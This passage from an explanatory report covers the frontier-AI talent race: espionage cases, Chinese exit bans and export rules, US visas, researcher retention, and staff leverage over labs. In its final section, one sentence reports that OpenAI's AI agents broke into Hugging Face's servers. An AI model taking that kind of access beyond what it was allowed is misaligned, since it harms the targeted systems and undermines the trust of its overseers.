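In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had relied partly on his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he offered to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. In August Judge Vince Chhabria, who is also handling the Alfozan case, ruled that this and the other evidence were not enough to prove espionage. He threw out all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing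 the remaining convictions (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. These designs would help someone build computing power, but they don't include a researcher's judgement or a recipe for mixing data and training a model on it. The best-documented theft from a frontier lab is therefore at least as easy to explain if progress depends mainly on compute as it is if progress depends mainly on talent.

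It is also unclear whether China gained anything. The Department of Justice described Ding's plans and his promises to investors, but did not describe a working supercomputer. In October 2026 the American government nevertheless sanctioned Ding's company, along with the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates, under a law against significant theft of trade secrets (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). The sanctions don't contradict Chhabria's ruling, because the law also covers theft for private benefit.

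### Thefts nobody hears about

Two criminal cases are weak evidence of how often spies succeed. Careless thieves are more likely to end up in court, so the public record probably makes thieves look clumsier than they are. A victim that discovers a theft may also keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public found out only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

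Even a lab that knows what it lost may not know whether the loss mattered. xAI found when it sued OpenAI that it is hard to connect missing information to anything a competitor has done, and a competitor in another country is even harder to investigate. Officials have reasons to emphasise the danger, and the OpenAI case shows that their public statements can go far beyond the charges. The public evidence is consistent with almost no successful thefts or with a large number of them.

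### Guarding a few people everyone can name

If only a few people at each lab know its most important secrets, the lab has fewer people to protect, but spies who can identify them also have fewer people to approach. Suppose a lab has 500 staff and a spy can approach five of them a year, with a 2% chance of success each time he approaches someone who knows a certain secret. If 50 people know it and he picks staff at random, his chance of getting it is about 1% a year. If five people know it, his chance falls to 0.1%. But if he has their names, his chance is almost 10% in both cases. Knowing the names therefore raises his chance about tenfold for the larger group and nearly a hundredfold for the smaller one.

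Frontier researchers have little anonymity. Their names appear on technical reports and in news stories about who has hired them, and recruiters keep lists of them. However, a lab can spend much more on protecting each researcher if it has only a few to protect. A security budget of $10 million a year provides $200,000 per person for 50 people, or $2 million per person for five.

Some labs train their staff to expect approaches from spies. OpenAI's security briefings describe Russian attempts to entrap American diplomats sexually, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Staff at leading labs also learn to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards before the cleaners come. These precautions help against outsiders but do little to stop a colleague who has decided to steal.

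The usual defence against a disloyal colleague is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that each person sees only what the job requires. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the arrest at OpenAI, security researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can see. Anthropic already requires more than one employee to authorise access to its core data. This slows people down slightly but doesn't stop them from talking to each other about their work.

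Strict compartments slow research. If a lab divides 100 researchers into five sealed groups of 20, one spy can give away only a fifth of its recipes, but the number of pairs of colleagues who can freely compare notes falls from 4,950 to 950. All five groups may also test the same failing idea. At 20 million yuan an experiment, the four repeats would waste 80 million.

Limiting each researcher to one part of a project most hinders the people who are supposed to set the pace. Zuckerberg wants a group small enough for each member to hold the whole project in their head, and the superstars Epoch AI describes can change many parts of a training run at once. Someone who may see only one part can do neither. A lab that believes in such people has to let them see everything, so the most attractive targets for spies have the fewest restrictions on what they can see.

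The Manhattan Project faced the same choice. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at Los Alamos be able to discuss each other's work, because he thought the bomb would take longer otherwise. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The Americans still built the bomb first, and strict compartments might have slowed them down.

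### Suspicion by nationality

Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to Leavy, and Ding is Chinese. But if labs respond to such cases by keeping citizens of certain countries away from their secrets, they can lose far more good researchers than spies. Suppose three of a lab's 1,000 employees are spies, and two of the three are among its 300 employees from one country. An employee from that country is then nearly five times as likely to be a spy as any other employee, but 298 of the 300 are innocent. If the lab dismisses all 300, it loses 30% of its staff and still has one spy.

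If a few hundred people set the pace, losing even a handful of them could matter, and some would take their judgement to a rival. Suspicion can also drive away people whom nobody has dismissed. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 61% had thought about leaving the country. They ran the survey as the Department of Justice was ending the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that many of these scientists felt treated them as suspects. But worried people were probably more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving never do.

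People who favour stricter vetting can reasonably reply that a government can put pressure on its citizens abroad through relatives at home, which it can't do to most other employees. A lab that ignores this also leaves the employees under pressure to face it alone. And the theft of one set of weights might harm the lab more than failing to hire the researchers whom stricter vetting would exclude.

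Nationality is a poor guide to who might be a spy, because a spy may work for an American partner such as Saudi Arabia, and one working for a competing company may come from anywhere. A lab can monitor every employee's behaviour instead. Since 2018, Google has used an AI system called Facade to look for suspicious patterns in employees' actions and the documents they open. But Facade was already running when Ding took his two thousand pages, so such monitoring does not stop every theft.

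How strict a lab's security should be depends partly on why the lab is ahead. If its lead comes from recipes, one spy can give most of it away, so the lab may accept losing some good people to keep spies out. A spy can take much less of a lead that comes from judgement, and the lab then has more to fear from making its best researchers feel unwelcome.

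## Visas and exit bans as instruments of the race

Labs compete for researchers mainly with money, but a state can also decide who enters and leaves the country. If a few hundred people set the pace of frontier AI, officials can list them by name and decide each case. Such a list would be pointless if the work were spread across a hundred thousand people, because no single departure would matter.

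States also have a stronger motive than labs to weaken a competitor, because only two countries, the United States and China, lead their race. If ten leading researchers move from China to the United States, one country loses ten and the other gains ten, so the gap between them in leading researchers changes by 20. Recruiting ten from France would change it by only ten.

Refusing a researcher a visa is a poor way to keep her from working for a rival country. An American export ban keeps a chip out of China, but a Chinese researcher who is refused an American visa is usually in China already. The United States would have to admit her to deprive China of her judgement. Entry limits can protect the recipes she might have learned in an American lab and taken home, but they tend to leave her judgement with China.

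Governments can target visas and exit bans by name only at researchers who have already shown what they can do, because nobody knows which students will matter later. Suppose one in 200 doctoral students in machine learning becomes a leading frontier researcher. To be sure of getting or keeping that student, a country must admit all 200 or stop them all from leaving. A doctorate also takes about five years, so student visas would hardly affect a race that ends in 18 months, though they could decide one that lasts 15 years.

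### China's travel approvals

China restricted the travel of some experts long before the present race. According to Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026), the limits applied to important university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies, and sometimes to their families. In Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), an executive at a Chinese AI chip company said that he and other staff with access to secrets had been under exit restrictions for years and needed strict approval even for a trip to Hong Kong.

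Officials have since turned to private companies that build AI models. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) repeats a report by The Information that some DeepSeek staff had to surrender their passports. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed government approval to travel abroad. These restrictions began early in the year, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg.

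One reason for the officials' concern was Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Two Chinese citizens founded it in Beijing and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion. China's planning agency blocked the deal in April 2026, and the authorities barred both founders from leaving the country. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* reports that the agency disregarded the Singapore address and examined where the engineers had gained their expertise. By that reasoning, a Chinese start-up can't escape the controls by moving its registration abroad.

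### The rules of September 2026

On 31 July 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, published new rules on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. Article 4 gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving, shown here in the translation from Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground | Length of the ban | Who decides |
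|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud, or for crossing the border illegally | Six months to three years after the penalty ends | Immigration authorities |
| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | Six months to three years after the person returns | A State Council department or the provincial government |
| Breaking rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | None stated | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments |

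Of the grounds for a Chinese exit ban, AI researchers have most to fear from the one concerning technology, under which a ban could last indefinitely. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can withhold notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (Hamamoto, 2026) raises the possibility that a researcher would then learn of the ban only at the airport.

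However, Song and Guan (2026) stress in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that officials can't use these rules against a researcher merely because of her job or employer. She must have broken a rule, though the breach need only be one that *may* endanger security. The ban is therefore an odd way to keep recipes in the country, because someone who has illegally shared one has already let it out. The ban can stop her from explaining it further, and it may frighten others into saying less.

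The travel approvals Bloomberg described must rest on some other power, since they apply to people who are not accused of breaking a rule. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, distinguish a formal exit ban from an employer's system for approving trips and holding passports. An older law also lets State Council departments stop any citizen whose departure may endanger national security or interests. China could therefore hold back a researcher before September, and could still do so if it repealed the new rules.

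China's State Council emphasised safety warnings for travellers in its summary of the rules, while Asia Times (2026) described them as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how. The rules cover both. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, told AFP that officials can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that only actual cases will show outsiders how they use the power (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). By 6 November Hamamoto had found no reported case of a ban on the technology ground and no detailed instructions for applying that ground.

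### Families

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chipmaking executives now needed approval for even short trips abroad. Two of its sources said government departments had already told several specialists about the requirement, and officials reportedly plan to extend it to more people over time.

Restricting travel by researchers' families makes sense if China wants its researchers to go abroad and then return. A researcher at a conference in San Francisco is less likely to accept a job there if her spouse and children are in Beijing and cannot join her.

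It is unclear how many families the policy covers. Newtalk describes a requirement for approval rather than a complete ban, and says it may not apply to every family. The chip executive told Sing Tao that his wife and children could travel as before and that his children could apply to study abroad. The foreign reports of the policy mostly repeat Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so they add little independent evidence.

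### The export list of October 2026

On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or central government work. The controls would also apply to running a restricted model abroad, but not to letting foreigners use it through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

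If the list takes effect, it will widen the reach of the exit rules, because officials can impose an exit ban on someone who breaches it. Song and Guan warn companies that a conversation, a laptop or remote access to a system might count as a transfer of technology. Suppose a researcher explains an unpublished training method to a foreign friend over dinner. The commerce ministry cannot keep her in China for this if no rule covers the method, but it may be able to once the method is on the list.

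The export list covers technologies rather than people, so a leading researcher who shares nothing on it breaks no export rule. AsiaOne reports that technology already public in papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The ministries' proposal would therefore put more conversations at risk of breaking export rules, but it would not turn the September rules into a general ban on travel by AI researchers.

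In the United States, by contrast, the "deemed export" rule treats a company that shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as having exported it to that person's home country. Hamamoto notes that the rule exempts permanent residents and fundamental research, and that American export law has no provision for stopping someone who holds such technology from leaving. A lab may therefore have to keep a researcher on a temporary visa away from work that a green card holder can see, even though export law does not stop an American who knows all of that work from travelling to Beijing.

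### American visas for stars and for students

A researcher with prizes and highly cited papers can use the O-1A visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" in fields such as science or business. The United States sets no annual limit on O-1A visas, and a lab that pays for fast processing can get a decision within weeks. She can also apply for a green card without an employer's help. If she was born in China, though, she may wait years for one, because people born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of the employment green cards issued each year.

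People earlier in their careers more often need an H-1B visa. Companies compete for 85,000 new visas a year in a lottery, while universities can apply outside it. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for a year. The government also changed the lottery for 2026 to favour applicants with high wages for their occupation and region.

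The fee does little to keep superstars out. It equals about five weeks' pay for an ordinary frontier researcher, who earns $1 million a year by Epoch AI's figure, but two years' pay for a postdoc on $50,000. A university is therefore much more likely than a frontier lab to give up on a candidate from abroad. Officials later explained that the fee does not apply to someone who switches from a student visa to an H-1B without leaving the country, which spares many graduates of American universities.

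The difficulty starts earlier for Chinese students. Since 2020 the United States has refused entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, but his administration also proposed limiting most foreign students' stays to four years at a time, less time than many doctorates take.

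A student deciding where to spend the next five years has to take such reversals into account. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, trace the uncertainty to 2018, when American officials began discussing a ban on all Chinese students and many students faced long delays in renewing their visas.

American policy is thus easier on people who could already be among the few hundred than on students who might join them later. China restricts established researchers more than students, and since October 2025 it has offered young foreign science and technology graduates a visa that requires no Chinese employer.

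### Who has stayed

For the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang used public profiles and personal websites to find out where 100 Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were in 2025. The names came from an earlier study, which had randomly picked 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and looked up all 675 authors. The 100 were the authors who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at an institution headquartered in the United States.

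Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. An average of about 2.3% left American institutions each year, whereas even Anthropic lost about 11% of its staff a year, by SignalFire's figures. Researchers seem to change countries much less readily than they change labs.

With a sample of 100, the true share of stayers could plausibly be from 79% to 92%. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by their headquarters, so a researcher in an American company's Beijing office could count as having stayed. Most of the 100 are probably not among the few hundred researchers who set the pace of frontier AI, since only 41 of the 87 stayers worked for companies and 40 were professors.

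The average also doesn't show how much a single return can matter. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. If a few hundred people are decisive, losing one researcher like Yang could matter more than keeping many less productive ones. Nobody knows, though, whether he would have built such a company without his years in America.

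CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found a similar pattern among students in an older study. Through 2018, nine out of ten Chinese citizens who completed an AI doctorate in the United States stayed for at least five years.

America has done less well at attracting newcomers. The Paulson Institute repeated its NeurIPS study for 2022 and found that the proportion of top researchers who came from China had risen from 29% to nearly half in three years. The share working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, and the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%.

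These figures mostly reflect growth in China rather than an exodus from the United States. In 2022, 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities, up from 27% in 2019 (KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*). Graduates of Chinese universities working at American institutions therefore made up about 16% of all top researchers in both years. Because there were so many more top researchers from Chinese universities by 2022, the share of them at American institutions fell from 56% to about a third.

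Visa policy is only one possible reason. Both governments restricted travel during the pandemic, and Chinese companies and universities were becoming better places to do frontier research. A student who can work on a leading model in Beijing has less reason to move abroad, even if the visa is easy to get.

### Whether exit bans pay

An exit ban can keep a particular person in the country, as it did with the founders of Manus. But it may also deter people already abroad from coming home, if they fear they will not be able to leave again.

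Suppose 1,000 leading Chinese researchers live in the United States. About 17 a year would return to China at the rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. Suppose also that China bars 200 people from leaving, and that 2% of them would otherwise have emigrated each year. The ban then keeps four people a year in China. If it also deters half of the 17 from returning, China loses eight or nine, more than it keeps. China gains only if the ban deters fewer than about a quarter of those who would have returned.

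This arithmetic treats everyone as equally valuable. If the 200 are far more productive than the average returner, China could gain even if it frightens most of the others away. The 200 may also know more recipes than people who have spent years at American universities. But the returners in the sample included two company founders and two people who took leading roles at large technology companies, so we can't assume that China loses only ordinary researchers.

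There is hardly any evidence yet on how many people the bans deter, because the travel approvals became public only in May 2026 and Sheehan and Zhuang's data end in 2025. The predictions so far are reasonable but untested. Bloomberg suggested that the controls may force ambitious young Chinese to choose between staying at home and leaving early in their careers. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued that holding back skilled workers will do more damage than China's limits on moving money abroad (Prior).

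Foreign companies may also hesitate to send staff to China. Two decrees of April 2026 let China impose exit bans on employees of foreign companies that help enforce foreign sanctions against it, according to The Jerusalem Post. A foreign lab that opened an office in Shanghai would have to consider whether its staff could leave the country.

Lost contacts could hurt China more than the United States because, as in Gan's catch-up model, a follower has more to learn. Much of that learning can continue through papers and released models, but Li, an analyst quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects the "tacit layer" of knowledge to stop moving. He thought elite researchers and founders might still have the means to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers became less mobile. Elite researchers in China have since faced travel approval requirements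 that money and connections may not overcome.

### What a refused visa costs

CSET's retention figure can be used to estimate when refusing students would be worthwhile. Suppose ten equally talented Chinese students apply for American visas, and nine would stay after their doctorates. If the United States admits all ten instead of refusing them, it gains the judgement of nine researchers and China loses it, which shifts the gap between the two countries by 18 researchers in America's favour. The tenth goes home with whatever she has learned. Refusing the group would help the United States only if that knowledge were worth more to China than the judgement of 18 researchers.

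This is unlikely for a student whose university will publish her work anyway, but much more plausible for someone who has spent two years on pretraining at a leading lab and knows its training methods. The security argument therefore supports controlling access to a lab's secrets more strongly than it supports turning away students at the border. The security argument would also be stronger if many of the nine who stayed passed secrets to China, but the few known spying cases can't establish how common that is.

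Most of the evidence that entry limits send work abroad concerns ordinary skilled workers. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, the economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals responded to tighter H-1B limits by hiring more people at their foreign offices, particularly in China, India and Canada. These hires still worked for American companies, so the study does not show that visa limits give a rival's labs more researchers. It does show that employers and workers find ways around visa limits, and star researchers have more ways to do so than most workers.

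The usual example of how an exit ban affects a decisive individual is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials suspected him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, they kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his technical knowledge would go out of date. It had aged by the time they let him go in 1955, but he still had his judgement, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. But the Soviet Union also gave China missiles and technical help in the late 1950s, so it is hard to know how much longer the programme would have taken without him.

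## What researchers can demand, and where they choose to work

A government can keep a researcher in the country, but it can't easily make her do her best work for a lab she distrusts. If a few hundred researchers set the pace of frontier AI, the labs need their goodwill, and some people who worry about AI hope the researchers will use that leverage to make the labs more careful.

### Exit and voice

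In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). For a researcher, exit means resigning or threatening to resign. Voice includes arguing in meetings, signing open letters and refusing to do certain work.

Voice works better when exit is possible, because managers listen more closely to someone who could leave. But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries were taking their customers. The customers who minded most switched first, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest, and public money covered the financial losses. A lab can lose its critics to a competitor in the same way.

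The hopeful argument is that decisive researchers can make a lab take more care by threatening to leave. This works only if losing them would harm the lab, the lab believes the threat, enough of them want the same thing, and the lab is able to grant it.

OpenAI's staff met all four conditions in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. OpenAI could not have carried on without them. Microsoft had promised them jobs, so they could leave without giving up their salaries or their work. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

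However, the staff were not demanding more caution. The board they defeated controlled a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Many employees also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Because nearly everyone signed, we can't tell from the revolt how much a few star researchers could have achieved alone.

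### What a departure costs the lab

The contest between two labs with 100 equally good researchers each suggests what a smaller group could demand. If ten people leave one lab and quit AI research, that lab has 90 of the remaining 190 researchers, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 47.4%. If they join the rival instead, their old lab has 90 of 200, and its chance falls to 45%.

| Contest for $100 billion | Chance at the start | Ten leave the field | Ten join one rival |
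|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 50% | 47.4%, a loss of $263 million a head | 45%, a loss of $500 million a head |
| Seven labs | 14.3% | 13.0%, a loss of $124 million a head | 12.9%, a loss of $143 million a head |

A lab that cares only about winning should make any concession that hurts its chances less than the departures would. In the two-lab contest, it would accept a safety rule that used up less than a tenth of its research effort to stop ten people from leaving the field, or as much as 18% to stop them from joining the rival.

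The ten would get much less if the lab could replace them. With replacements who did 90% as much, the lab's chance would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point if the ten left the field, and the lab would give up at most 1% of its research to keep them. So this kind of bargaining power depends on the researchers being hard to replace as well as decisive.

A lab may also find it easier to raise researchers' pay than to meet their demands for caution. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 on condition that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence it built. The board met once. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their pay and their staff's, and they stayed.

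Another difficulty is that the researchers who worry most about AI often work on safety, and a lab could lose many of them without falling behind in the race. Their work has some commercial value. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a careers advice organisation, points out that training models on people's ratings of their answers began as a safety technique and also made the models more useful. But for a lab that cares mostly about speed, losing a worried pretraining researcher would be a bigger setback than losing a safety researcher.

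### When leaving helps a less careful rival

Joining the rival is the stronger threat, but a researcher who cares about safety may not want to carry it out. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if her employer wins and 30% if the rival does. If each lab is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 25%. If she and nine colleagues join the rival, the risk rises to 25.5%. Her managers can work this out, so they have reason to think she is bluffing. The threat is credible only if the rival is at least as careful as her employer.

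Leaving the field also helps the rival, though about half as much, and raises the risk to 25.3%. That figure leaves out any benefit from slowing the race, which could easily be larger than the increase in risk.

The threat may still be worth making. Suppose the lab could adopt a rule that takes a tenth of its research effort and cuts its own risk from 20% to 15%. The overall risk would then fall to 22.9%, even though the rule would make the careless rival more likely to win. If the ten could bind themselves to join the rival when the lab refused, they would lower the expected risk as long as the lab was at least 20% likely to give in. But once the lab has refused, leaving would only make matters worse, so they have to convince their managers that they would go anyway, perhaps out of anger or because they have promised it in public.

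The bidding war adds to the problem by making it more expensive for researchers to leave the field than to join a competitor. A researcher on $30 million a year loses no pay by moving to a rival that matches her salary, but she gives up $30 million a year if she leaves the field.

The credibility problem is much smaller when many labs compete. In the seven-lab contest, ten researchers who leave the field harm their employer 87% as much as ten who join a rival, so researchers who refuse to work for a rival lose little bargaining power.

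A researcher can also make the stronger threat in good conscience if a more careful lab wants to hire her. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, said that safety had taken a back seat to products, and soon joined Anthropic. After he resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team rather than strengthening it.

### Strikes and pledges

Researchers can also withhold their work without resigning. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier lab, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). They wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to harm people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Lovely reports that if Google refused, they were considering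 "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to significantly improve Google's main AI products but continue minor updates to avoid detection.

In the contest, ten strikers set their lab back as much as ten people who leave the field, but they keep their salaries and can return to normal work whenever the lab gives in. Managers would struggle to identify the strikers, because most research ideas fail anyway. But a strike puts no pressure on managers who don't notice it, so the strikers would have to announce it without revealing who was taking part.

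*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* proposes that researchers pledge to stop advancing AI for an agreed number of months if enough people at every frontier lab make the same pledge. A website would show how many had signed at each lab but keep their names secret until the numbers were high enough.

Such a pledge removes the worry about helping a careless rival. If ten people stop work at each of two labs, each lab has 90 of the remaining 180 researchers and still has a 50% chance of winning. But because neither lab has lost ground to the other, neither has any to regain by making concessions to its staff. A joint walk-out is therefore a poor way to bargain with individual labs. It would slow the race directly and perhaps frighten governments into acting.

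The proposal is still only an idea, and it faces serious practical problems. The organisers would have to check that people work where they claim to without alerting their employers, and researchers in China might risk more than their jobs. The proposal was inspired by biologists who agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. But those biologists were not giving up salaries in the millions, and they did not face half a dozen rich companies ready to overtake them.

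### What 1,171 people asked for

Frontier researchers did agree on a public request in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the American government to back international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later if AI began to improve faster than people could understand or control it. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) stresses that the request does not ask anyone to slow down now.

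The statement had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July. By the next day it had more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google.

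The statement addresses Washington because no lab could grant the request alone. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

The number of signatures shows that concern is widespread, but it is weak evidence of bargaining power. Nobody threatened to leave, several signatories run the companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text. The signatories also hold all kinds of jobs, and nobody knows how many of them are among the few hundred researchers who supposedly set the pace.

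### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next morning, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

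Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether rather than moving to a rival, as Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI. This made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. But in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026), he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later.

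Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. But he stayed because he thought the company was trying its best. The blogger paddo points out in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Amodei also agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and kept building.

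Coxon's exit probably mattered much less to Anthropic than what he said when he left. Even if he was one of 100 decisive researchers, his leaving the field would lower the lab's chance of winning the two-lab contest by only a quarter of a percentage point. But Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his posts and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Amodei also called for pacing the frontier that September, but he can't have got the idea from Coxon, because he had signed the statement in July.

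### What staff changed at OpenAI

The case for staff influence is stronger at OpenAI. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the researchers had openly criticised.

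OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy. People close to the AI companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash and safety incidents, and that they preferred to shape regulation once they thought some was inevitable.

Brockman's donation is the best evidence that the researchers changed something, because he gave up his plan after they objected, though he may have had other reasons too. OpenAI's support for the two bills is weaker evidence, because a company that expects regulation has good reason to back the version it likes best. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which suggests that people outside the company noticed their influence, although a White House official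 called the company an incredible partner.

Staff have had less success when their demands would be expensive for their employers. In February 2026, workers at OpenAI, Google and other companies urged their employers to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of their AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Nearly a thousand Google employees and more than a hundred at OpenAI signed a letter against using the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Both companies still agreed to classified work for "any lawful use".

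Google's employees had done better a few years earlier. After they protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for military AI, Google let the contract lapse in 2019 and promised not to build AI for weapons. But Palantir took over the contract, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise from its principles, as Fortune (2026) reports. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told the magazine that layoffs had weakened staff since then. Layoffs, though, mostly threaten people a company can replace, and a researcher with three other job offers has much less to fear.

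Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's researchers complicated its later attempts to reach a deal, according to Curi. But Amodei himself had objected to the surveillance of Americans, so it is hard to tell how much of the refusal was due to his staff.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI has also shown that it will dismiss safety researchers. In autumn 2026 it fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 1 October, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) confirms, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) appeared the next day. Some accounts misdate the firings to 9 October, the day OpenAI publicly defended its decision.

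OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said exactly what they did.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other labs on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' open letter of 8 October says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

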